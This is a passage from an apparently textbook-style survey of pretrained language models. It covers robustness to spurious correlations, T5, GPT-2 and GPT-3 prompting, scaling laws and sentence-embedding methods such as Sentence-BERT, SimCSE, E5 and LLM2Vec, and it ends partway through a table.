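Larger models and longer fine-tuning also helped. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI for up to 20 passes instead of the usual three or four.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
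| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so stopping when the MultiNLI score levelled off would have missed the later gains on HANS.

The improvement depended on a few exceptions in the training data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MultiNLI pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They removed the pairs that most resembled these. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models fell back to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training data.

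The gains also did not extend to every such test. On pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, such as whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart, BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the low scores to longer and more complex sentences, which need more counterexamples.

Results on HANS also vary by chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports large differences in HANS scores between BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary test set. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored only 52.4% overall after ordinary fine-tuning. On the pairs where the shared-word rule fails, it averaged 9.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8. The paper's best training method for discouraging shortcuts raised the overall score to 65.0%.

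Greater size alone has not solved the problem in the decoders tested. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites earlier work in which GPT-3, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa. Models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning, can avoid MultiNLI's shortcuts but may still do badly. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a decoder with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. Gemma 3 1B, a chat model with one billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Strengthening a few attention heads that help it process sentence structure raised this to 54.9%. The model is too small to be a good guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

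## T5, GPT-3 and tasks stated in text

Fine-tuning GPT or BERT required adding an output layer for each task. T5, which Google released in 2019, needed no such layer because it generated every answer as text, but it still learned each task from labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt a task from a prompt alone, with no change to their weights.

### Every task as text in and text out

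In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer. They put a short prefix before each input to name the task. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the target output is "Das ist gut." For MultiNLI, the input is a prefix followed by the two sentences, and the target output is *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*.

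T5 outputs even numerical ratings as text. One GLUE task asks for the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The team rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to write it out as a string, so 2.57 became "2.6".

Every task then has the same loss as next-word prediction, computed only over the tokens of the answer. The model could answer an entailment question with an unrelated word such as *hamburger*. The team would have counted such an answer as wrong, but no fine-tuned model gave one. Changing the wording of the prefixes made little difference.

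T5 has an encoder that reads the input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output while attending to the encoder's vectors. Its pretraining task resembles BERT's. It might replace *for inviting* and *last* in "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" with two different markers. The model must then write the first marker followed by *for inviting*, the second marker followed by *last*, and a closing marker. The baseline version hides 15% of tokens this way.

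The text came from a month of web pages, which were mostly menus, error messages and other unusable text. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates program code, and removed repeated passages. This left about 750 GB of English text, which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

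### Which choices mattered

Because all tasks shared one format, the T5 team could change a single design choice and measure its effect on every task. The baseline model had 220 million parameters and was pretrained on 34 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as BERT. Across ten training runs, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on GLUE, 0.3 on SQuAD and 0.4 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, so differences of less than a point may be chance. SQuAD scores here count only answers that match a reference answer exactly.

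| Version | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| No pretraining | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| *Architecture* | | | |
| Encoder and decoder share weights | 82.8 | 80.6 | 70.7 |
| Decoder only, reads the input both ways | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Decoder only, reads left to right | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| *Pretraining task* | | | |
| Continue a text | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
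| Put shuffled tokens back in order | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Restore hidden spans of about three tokens | 83.5 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| Hide 50% of tokens instead of 15% | 81.3 | 79.8 | 70.3 |
| *Text* | | | |
| C4 without the cleaning | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
| Wikipedia and books | 83.7 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| 1/64 of the tokens, repeated 64 times | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| 1/4,096 of the tokens, repeated 4,096 times | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |

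Pretraining made the largest difference, except in English-to-French translation, which has so much labelled data that scores were almost equal with and without pretraining.

Whether input tokens could attend to later ones mattered most among the architectural differences. The two decoder-only versions have the same number of weights and differ only in this, yet their SQuAD scores are 18 points apart. The baseline's size does not explain its lead over them. Its encoder and decoder together have twice as many weights as a single decoder, but making them share one set of weights lowered scores only slightly.

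Models pretrained to restore hidden text scored 3.7 points higher on GLUE and 7 points higher on SuperGLUE than models pretrained to continue a text. The method of hiding text made little difference, within limits. Raffel and colleagues therefore advised choosing the method that needs the least computation, which favours hiding whole spans because the model then has less text to generate.

Cleaning the pretraining text improved results on every task. The higher SuperGLUE score from pretraining on Wikipedia and books comes almost entirely from one reading task, where exact-match accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.9%. Many of that task's passages are from fiction, so the gain is better evidence for matching the pretraining text to the target task than for using books in general. Repeating the text 64 times did little harm, but with thousands of repeats the training loss fell while the scores got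 worse, which suggests that the model was memorising the text.

In the T5 experiments, gradual unfreezing, a technique from ULMFiT, slightly lowered scores on every task. Pretraining on a mixture of labelled tasks, the nearest equivalent to pretraining on ImageNet, gave scores of 79.9 on GLUE and 65.4 on SuperGLUE, well below those from pretraining on raw text.

Raffel and colleagues then trained five sizes of T5 on about a trillion tokens each. GLUE test scores rose from 77.4 with 60 million parameters to 82.7 with 220 million and 90.3 with 11 billion. The largest model scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where people scored 89.8, and had the best published result on 18 of 24 tasks, though on none of the translation tasks. Increasing the model's size raised GLUE scores more than changing its design did. Going from 220 million to 11 billion parameters added 7.6 points on the test sets. At 220 million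 parameters, longer pretraining added 1.5 points on the validation sets, and all the other improvements together added 1.2.

### GPT-2 and the tasks already present in web text

T5 learned to translate from a dataset of sentences paired with their translations. But web pages also contain translations, questions with answers, and articles with summaries. Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that a language model has to learn such tasks to predict this text well.

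Suppose that a page contains a question q followed by its answer a. By the chain rule, the language model's loss on the page splits into two parts:

−log P(q, a) = −log P(q) − log P(a | q)

The second part is the same as the loss for training a question-answering system on that pair. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore answer as well as possible, without a label marking which words are the answer. This argument assumes an ideal model, and real training may fall far short of one. In small preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

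The argument also requires text that contains many kinds of task, which novels or news alone might not supply. The team collected about 8 million documents from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net votes. One document includes a translation in passing, quoting a man who hates the word *perfume* but likes the French *parfum* somewhat better. The team trained GPT-2, a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters, on this collection and then tested it on several tasks without fine-tuning. In the table, ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person, and BLEU does the same for translations.

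| Task | Prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, F1 | The passage, the earlier questions and answers, and "A:" | 55 | People, 89 |
| News summaries, ROUGE | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences, 21.0; the first three, 31.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | Example pairs and a French sentence | 11.5 | Best system trained without translated pairs, 33.5 |
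| Factual questions, % correct | Example questions with answers, and a question | 4.1 | Systems that search for documents, 30 to 50 |

The score of 55 on questions about a passage matched or beat those of three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. But part of that score came from simple tricks, such as answering a *who* question with any name in the passage. The summaries often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and scored barely better than random sentences from the article.

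The prompt "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short summary, still raised GPT-2's ROUGE score for summarization from 15.0 to 21.4. The translation result surprised Radford and colleagues, who had filtered out pages in other languages and afterwards found only 10 MB of French in the data. They judged GPT-2's performance far from usable in practice, but it improved steadily with model size, and even the largest model had not fully fitted its training text.

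### How a GPT-3 prompt works

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and a similar design. It trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with three kinds of prompt:

- A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives no examples.
- A one-shot prompt adds one worked example.
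- A few-shot prompt includes as many examples as fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, because any learning takes place while the model reads the prompt.

A two-example prompt for film reviews could read "Favourable or unfavourable? A warm, funny film: favourable. Two wasted hours: unfavourable. Not dull but moving:". For a task with fixed options, the program compares the options' probabilities, as OpenAI had already done with GPT. If an option is several tokens long, the program uses the average log probability per token.

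Suppose that each label is one token and that the model gives *favourable* a probability of 0.03 and *unfavourable* 0.04. The program would pick *unfavourable*, perhaps only because the model finds that word likelier in general. On three of the datasets, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by each option's probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". If those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.002, the scores become

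0.03 / 0.001 = 30 for *favourable* and 0.04 / 0.002 = 20 for *unfavourable*

and the answer changes. Results from prompting thus depend on the scoring rule as well as on the model.

### GPT-3's scores by size and task

The team trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens. The table shows results for four of them on SuperGLUE's development sets and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

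| Parameters | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

Larger models did better with every kind of prompt and gained more from examples. On LAMBADA, the examples showed that the answer must be exactly one word, which nothing else in the prompt indicates. Adding them lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10, to far above the previous best of 68.0%.

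Other abilities, such as arithmetic, appeared more suddenly as the model grew. With 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time. With 175 billion, it solved every two-digit addition and 80.2% of three-digit ones. Memorisation could explain little of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions.

The next table compares GPT-3, given 32 examples per task, with fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE's test sets.

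| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned BERT-large | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 94.8 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 92.5 | 71.3 | 90.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 91.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 92.5 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Same or different sense of a word (WiC) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 89.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 |

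GPT-3 did slightly better overall than BERT-large, which had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples, but fell far short of the best fine-tuned models. It came closest to them on tasks that resemble continuing a text. On trivia questions, it scored 71.2%, above the 68.0% of a fine-tuned system that could also search Wikipedia. On the harder set of questions from school English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model.

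GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, whatever wording the team tried. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the tasks where GPT-3 did poorly require comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that reading only from left to right was part of the cause. A left-to-right decoder had already ranked last for fine-tuning in T5's experiments. The GPT-3 team used one anyway because it makes generating text and computing probabilities straightforward.

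Some test material also remained in the training text because of a bug in the program meant to remove it. The team found little effect on most scores but marked a few as doubtful. All these results date from 2020 and do not show what models can do in 2026.

### Whether examples teach a task or identify it

The examples in a prompt might teach the model something new, or they might only indicate which previously learned task to perform. Brown and colleagues raised this question and thought the answer varied by task.

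GPT-3's translation results suggest that examples help the model identify a task it can already do. From French to English, it had a BLEU score of 21.2 with no example and 33.7 with one. A single sentence pair is too little to teach French, so it must have helped the model use knowledge it already had. The results on artificial tasks suggest something closer to learning. Given a word with a random symbol or space between its letters, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are probably rare in web text.

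In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompt examples with random ones to test whether models learn the task from the examples. They used six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Scores fell by at most about five points in nearly all models, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. If the models had learned the task from the examples, random labels should have removed most of the benefit.

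Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most tests. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. It made little difference when the model instead scored the text's probability given each label, since it then did not have to produce a label. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show what the texts look like, which labels are possible and the format in which texts and labels are paired.

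However, the labels did matter in some of their tests. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so making every label wrong is a stricter test. In that test, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

Two replies cited in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reached different conclusions. *Ground-truth labels matter* found that the importance of correct labels varies greatly with the task and the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* found that large models tend to follow deliberately swapped labels, while small ones mostly ignore the swap.

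These findings are compatible if models rely on what they learned in pretraining when the task is familiar. Sentiment and entailment are common in web text, so a model can identify them from the format and disregard a few odd labels. It can't do this with an arbitrary puzzle that pretraining didn't cover. Min and colleagues' evidence is therefore strong for familiar classification tasks but doesn't extend to new ones.

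### Scaling laws

GPT-3 was an expensive bet that a much larger model would be much better. The main reason to expect this came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters and in the amounts of text and computation used to train it. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth or width had little effect.

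A later version of the law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), combines the effects of N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is never fully predictable. A and B are constants fitted to training runs. Doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling the text reduces the third by 18%. Returns are therefore predictable but diminishing. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text.

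Because training takes about 6 · N · D arithmetic operations, the law also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended very large models with relatively little text, and GPT-3's designers followed this advice, training it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found instead, from more than 400 training runs, that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It consistently outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs.

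By the 20-to-1 rule, GPT-3's training budget of about 3.2 × 10²³ operations would have been better used on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. But the rule minimises only training compute. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer, because it needs less compute for each answer. In one calculation from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on 367 billion tokens matches the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train, but once each has processed 200 billion tokens for users, its total compute for training and use is 2.6% lower.

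Researchers are still studying why loss follows a power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast loss falls with more text from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely match training runs on two datasets. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) obtained scaling laws even from random walks on graphs without power-law structure, although these laws are often attributed to power laws already present in language. The statistics of language may therefore determine how fast loss falls without being the reason it follows a power law.

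Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. They trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula based on loss.

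### What training after pretraining adds

Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up next-word prediction alone would eventually reach its limits. The loss gives every token equal weight, whether it belongs to a crucial fact or is filler, and a useful assistant has to pursue a goal as well as predict text. They suggested learning the training objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

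In 2025 and 2026, the first stage in building a large language model is pretraining on a very large amount of text, which supplies most of the model's knowledge of language and the world. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Without this second stage, a model given a request to summarise an article may continue with another request, because web pages contain lists of exercises. Instruction training makes a summary the likely continuation, so users no longer need to supply a page of examples or a cue such as "TL;DR:".

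Reinforcement learning comes next and can improve the model beyond imitation, because the reward depends on whether an attempt succeeds, for instance whether a program passes its tests. It still relies on pretraining to make success possible in the first place. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

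With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81%, so training soon has a success to reinforce. The chance falls to 0.0016% if p is one in a million, and the model would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

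## Text embeddings made from pretrained language models

Embeddings are still used alongside models that answer in text because a search system cannot run a large network over millions of documents for every query. It can instead compute a vector for each document in advance and compare the query's vector with the stored ones. Since 2019, researchers have usually made such vectors by training a pretrained language model a little further.

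### Sentence-BERT and the trouble with untuned vectors

BERT compares two sentences by reading them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the network, one for each pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimate in *Sentence-BERT* that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Encoding each sentence separately as a vector takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and comparing the vectors takes about a hundredth of a second.

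Many people were already making sentence vectors from BERT, either by averaging its output vectors or by taking the vector of the classification token. Reimers and Gurevych tested these vectors by comparing their cosines with human similarity ratings on seven datasets and by training SentEval's classifiers on them. Scores on the similarity test are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

| Sentence vector | Similarity, by cosine | Accuracy with a trained classifier |
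|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| BERT, classification token | 29.2 | 84.7 |
| BERT, average of output vectors | 54.8 | 84.9 |
| InferSent | 65.0 | 85.6 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.2 | 85.1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.9 | 87.4 |

BERT vectors without fine-tuning worked better than GloVe vectors as input to a classifier, but worse when texts were compared by cosine similarity. A classifier learns how much weight to give each dimension, while cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike. BERT is pretrained to produce vectors from which output layers, with their own weights, can predict hidden words and whether one text follows another. As with Skip-Thought, this training does not require sentences with similar meanings to have high cosine similarity, and a few dimensions with large values can dominate the result.

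BERT's vectors already contained much of the information that seemed to be missing. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) tested whitening, a linear transformation that makes the dimensions uncorrelated and equally variable. It raised BERT's average similarity score from 56.7 to 66.3 without changing the network's weights.

Sentence-BERT instead fine-tunes BERT on InferSent's source task, natural language inference. Like InferSent, it encodes the two sentences separately. It averages BERT's output vectors for each sentence into u and v, and predicts the label from

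softmax(W · [u; v; |u − v|])

This takes less than 20 minutes, after which the classifier W is no longer needed. Adding the difference |u − v| to u and v raised the correlation on a development set from 66.0 to 80.8, probably because the difference leads training to place matching sentences close together.

Encoding sentences separately can reduce performance. On a dataset of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, Sentence-BERT scored 74.1, nearly matching the 74.8 of an ordinary BERT that reads both arguments together. When the test topic was missing from the training data, Sentence-BERT scored 50.7 and BERT scored 57.2.

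### Contrastive training

Sentence-BERT's classifier shapes the cosine only indirectly. Contrastive training works on the cosine itself. Each batch contains N pairs of matching texts with vectors hᵢ and hᵢ⁺, and the other pairs supply the wrong answers. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺) / τ)], where j runs over all N pairs

This is a softmax like skip-gram's, except that the sum covers only the texts in the batch instead of a whole vocabulary. The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the softmax separates similar cosines. Take an invented batch of three pairs, with τ = 0.1:

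| Sentence | Cosine with "An animal is running" | With "Someone is on the water" | With "An animal is resting" | Probability of the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog runs on the grass | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| A man rides in a small boat | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| A dog sleeps by the fire | 0.6 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.49 | 0.72 |

For the first sentence, the probability is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e⁶) ≈ 0.84. Most of the batch's loss comes from the sentence about the sleeping dog, whose vector is as close to that of the running animal sentence as to that of the resting animal sentence, so training mainly moves the sleeping dog and running animal vectors apart. Lowering τ to 0.01 would reduce the loss on the first two sentences to almost nothing and leave the loss on the third nearly unchanged.

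The method needs matching pairs, and SimCSE showed that a sentence can be paired with itself. Gao and colleagues ran each of a million Wikipedia sentences through BERT twice with dropout on. Dropout is random, so each sentence produced two slightly different vectors, which served as the pair. This raised BERT's average score on sentence-similarity tests from 56.7 to 76.3, above Sentence-BERT, which was trained on human-labeled data.

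Changing the sentence itself worked less well than using dropout alone, which scored 82.5 on a development set. Deleting a word scored 75.9, and swapping in a synonym scored 77.4. With the same dropout pattern both times, the score fell to 43.6. The two vectors are then identical and their cosine is always 1, so training can push different sentences apart but gets no signal to keep similar ones together.

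Gao and colleagues also trained a version on labeled sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They treated a sentence and one it entails as a match, and added a sentence that contradicts the first to the batch as a hard negative, a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. This raised the score to 81.6, almost seven points above Sentence-BERT trained on the same two datasets.

Gao and colleagues explain the gains with two measures. Alignment is the average squared distance between matching sentences, and uniformity is how evenly the vectors spread out. Untuned BERT has good alignment, but its vectors lie in a narrow cone. Whitening and SimCSE both spread the vectors out, but whitening moves matching sentences apart, while SimCSE keeps them close.

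This can't be the whole explanation. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) found that of three half-billion-parameter models, the one with the best alignment had the worst scores. In the models they trained from scratch, contrastive training even made uniformity worse.

### E5 and the MTEB benchmark

SimCSE's vectors worked well for rating sentence similarity but poorly for search, where a short question must be matched to a long passage that answers it. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced E5, a family of models for both tasks, trained in two stages.

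The first stage uses pairs of texts that occur naturally on the web, such as a question and an upvoted answer, a Reddit post and a comment, or a paper's title and its abstract. The team collected about 1.3 billion pairs, many of them poor matches. They trained a first model on all of them and used it to rank each pair's passage against a million random ones. They kept the 270 million pairs whose passage ranked first or second. The filter works because networks tend to learn clean examples in noisy data before they memorise the bad ones.

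A batch in this stage holds 32,768 pairs, so each query has 32,767 wrong passages. On six search datasets, the average score rose from 45.8 with batches of about a thousand pairs to 51.6 with the full batch size. Filtering added 1.6 points, even though it removed most of the data.

The second stage fine-tunes E5 on three labelled datasets, two of search questions and one of inference pairs. For the search data, E5 also learns to match the scores of a slower model that processes the query and passage together.

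Wang and colleagues tested E5 on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, introduced in *MTEB* (2022), which covered eight types of task and 112 languages. Its English part had 56 datasets in seven groups: classification, clustering, deciding whether two texts match, reordering search results, retrieval, similarity and judging summaries. The benchmark's fixed data and metrics make models comparable, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard. The table gives scores for three of the groups and the average over all 56 datasets. The models in it that are built on BERT are the size of BERT-base.

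| Model | Classification | Retrieval | Similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 57.3 | 21.6 | 61.9 | 42.0 |
| BERT, untuned | 61.7 | 10.6 | 54.4 | 38.3 |
| SimCSE, no labels | 62.5 | 20.3 | 74.3 | 45.5 |
| E5, web pairs only | 67.9 | 42.9 | 69.5 | 55.6 |
| BERT, E5's labelled data only | 68.7 | 41.5 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| E5, both stages | 72.6 | 48.7 | 81.0 | 60.4 |

BERT again scores higher than GloVe on classification, where a classifier is trained on the vectors, but lower on retrieval and similarity, where the vectors are compared by cosine. SimCSE is far ahead of GloVe on similarity but slightly behind it on retrieval, so a good similarity score is a poor guide to retrieval performance. Training on the web pairs alone works about as well as training on the labelled data alone, and using both raises the score by roughly five points.

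The type of labelled data used for fine-tuning also affects retrieval. E5 scored 42.9 on retrieval before fine-tuning, 38.3 after fine-tuning only on inference pairs, and 50.3 after fine-tuning only on search questions.

After only its first stage of training, E5 became the first model without labelled data to beat BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, on a widely used set of 15 retrieval datasets. E5 scored 42.9 overall to BM25's 41.7. BM25 was still well ahead on some of the datasets, including a fact-checking one that depends on exact words, where it scored 75.3 to E5's 63.4.

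A model's average score on MTEB depends on which datasets the benchmark includes and how they are weighted. The second English version has 41 datasets and two official averages, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). One is the mean over all datasets, and the other is the mean of the averages for each task type. Summarisation has only one dataset, so it makes up 1/41 of the first average and 1/7 of the second. In the original MTEB experiments, none of the more than 30 models tested was best at everything.

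### LLM2Vec

By 2024 the best pretrained models were decoders with billions of parameters. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, turned four of them into encoders in three steps:

1. Remove the decoder's left-to-right restriction on attention, so that every token can attend to every other.
2. Train the model to restore hidden tokens. To restore token i it uses the vector at position i − 1, because a decoder has learned to predict each token from the position before it.
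3. Apply SimCSE's contrastive training with dropout.

Steps 2 and 3 use only Wikipedia text and adjust a small set of added weights. For a model with seven or eight billion parameters, step 2 takes 100 minutes and step 3 takes three hours on one graphics processor. The next table gives averages on MTEB's 56 English datasets.

| Model | Original attention | Step 1 only | Steps 1 and 2 | All steps |
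|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | 35.1 | – | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | – | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |

Letting Llama 3 attend to later tokens without further training damaged it badly, as one would expect, since it had never done so before. The same change improved Mistral. BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers had trained it partly with two-way attention, but they had no direct evidence.

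In every model, the contrastive step added more than the first two steps combined. The decoders needed only about 128,000 sentences for this step. E5-large, which has about 300 million parameters, had scored 56.6 before fine-tuning, but it needed 270 million pairs of texts. The choice of attention matters less after training on 1.5 million labelled examples, when the converted models scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the same decoders with their original attention.

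A question and its answer may share few words, which makes it hard to find the answer using a vector of the question. In *LLM2VEC-GEN*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to output a vector for the response it would probably write, without generating that response. They added ten special tokens to the query and trained these tokens, plus a small output network, to match an LLM2Vec embedding of the model's own response. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the average score on the second English version of MTEB rose from 56.8 to 61.9.

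### Whether encoders or decoders are better

Converted decoders rank near the top of MTEB, but they are also much larger than BERT and were trained on far more text. Their rank therefore doesn't show that next-word prediction is a better pretraining task for embeddings.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compares masked language modelling with next-word prediction. The researchers trained 38 models of 210 million to one billion parameters, usually on 100 billion tokens. They kept the architecture and data the same and varied only the pretraining task, then fine-tuned every model with two-way attention. Masked language modelling was generally better, especially for answering questions about a passage. Next-word prediction did as well or better at labelling individual tokens, and the gap in retrieval narrowed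 as the models grew.

Models trained on next-word prediction also learned faster at first, outperforming those trained on masked-word prediction in text classification and question answering for about the first quarter of training, perhaps because they learn from every token. The best schedule used both tasks. Training on next-word prediction for the first quarter and masked-word prediction for the rest reliably beat masked-word prediction alone. Further training on masked-word prediction also gave better results when it started from a finished decoder than from a finished encoder.

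Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found a similar benefit when adapting existing encoders to medical text. Training the encoders to predict the next word before briefly returning to masked-word prediction raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English, compared with using masked-word prediction throughout. The gain disappeared when they froze the lowest eight layers during next-word training.

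The Ettin models, from *Seq vs Seq* (2025), are pairs of encoders and decoders of matching size, from 17 million to one billion parameters. Both members of a pair were trained on the same data, up to 1.7 trillion tokens. Lac and Wu (2026) write in *NeoMME* that the encoders are better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. At one billion parameters, the encoder led by less than two points in both classification and retrieval, while the decoder led by 8.3 points in generation.

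Converting Ettin's decoders with another 50 billion tokens of masked training did not reliably close the gap with its encoders. At the largest size, the converted decoder came within about 0.1 points of the encoder on one of the two tests, but did worse on the other than it had before conversion.

Okada and colleagues put encoders and decoders through both contrastive stages that embedding models such as E5 receive, which neither Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues nor the Ettin comparison did. They trained the models from scratch with the same tokeniser, text and number of parameters, and gave them the same contrastive training, during which the decoders switched to two-way attention. They also adapted decoders that had already been trained on about 10 trillion tokens, compared with 10 or 20 billion for the models trained from scratch.

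| Test | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Decoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
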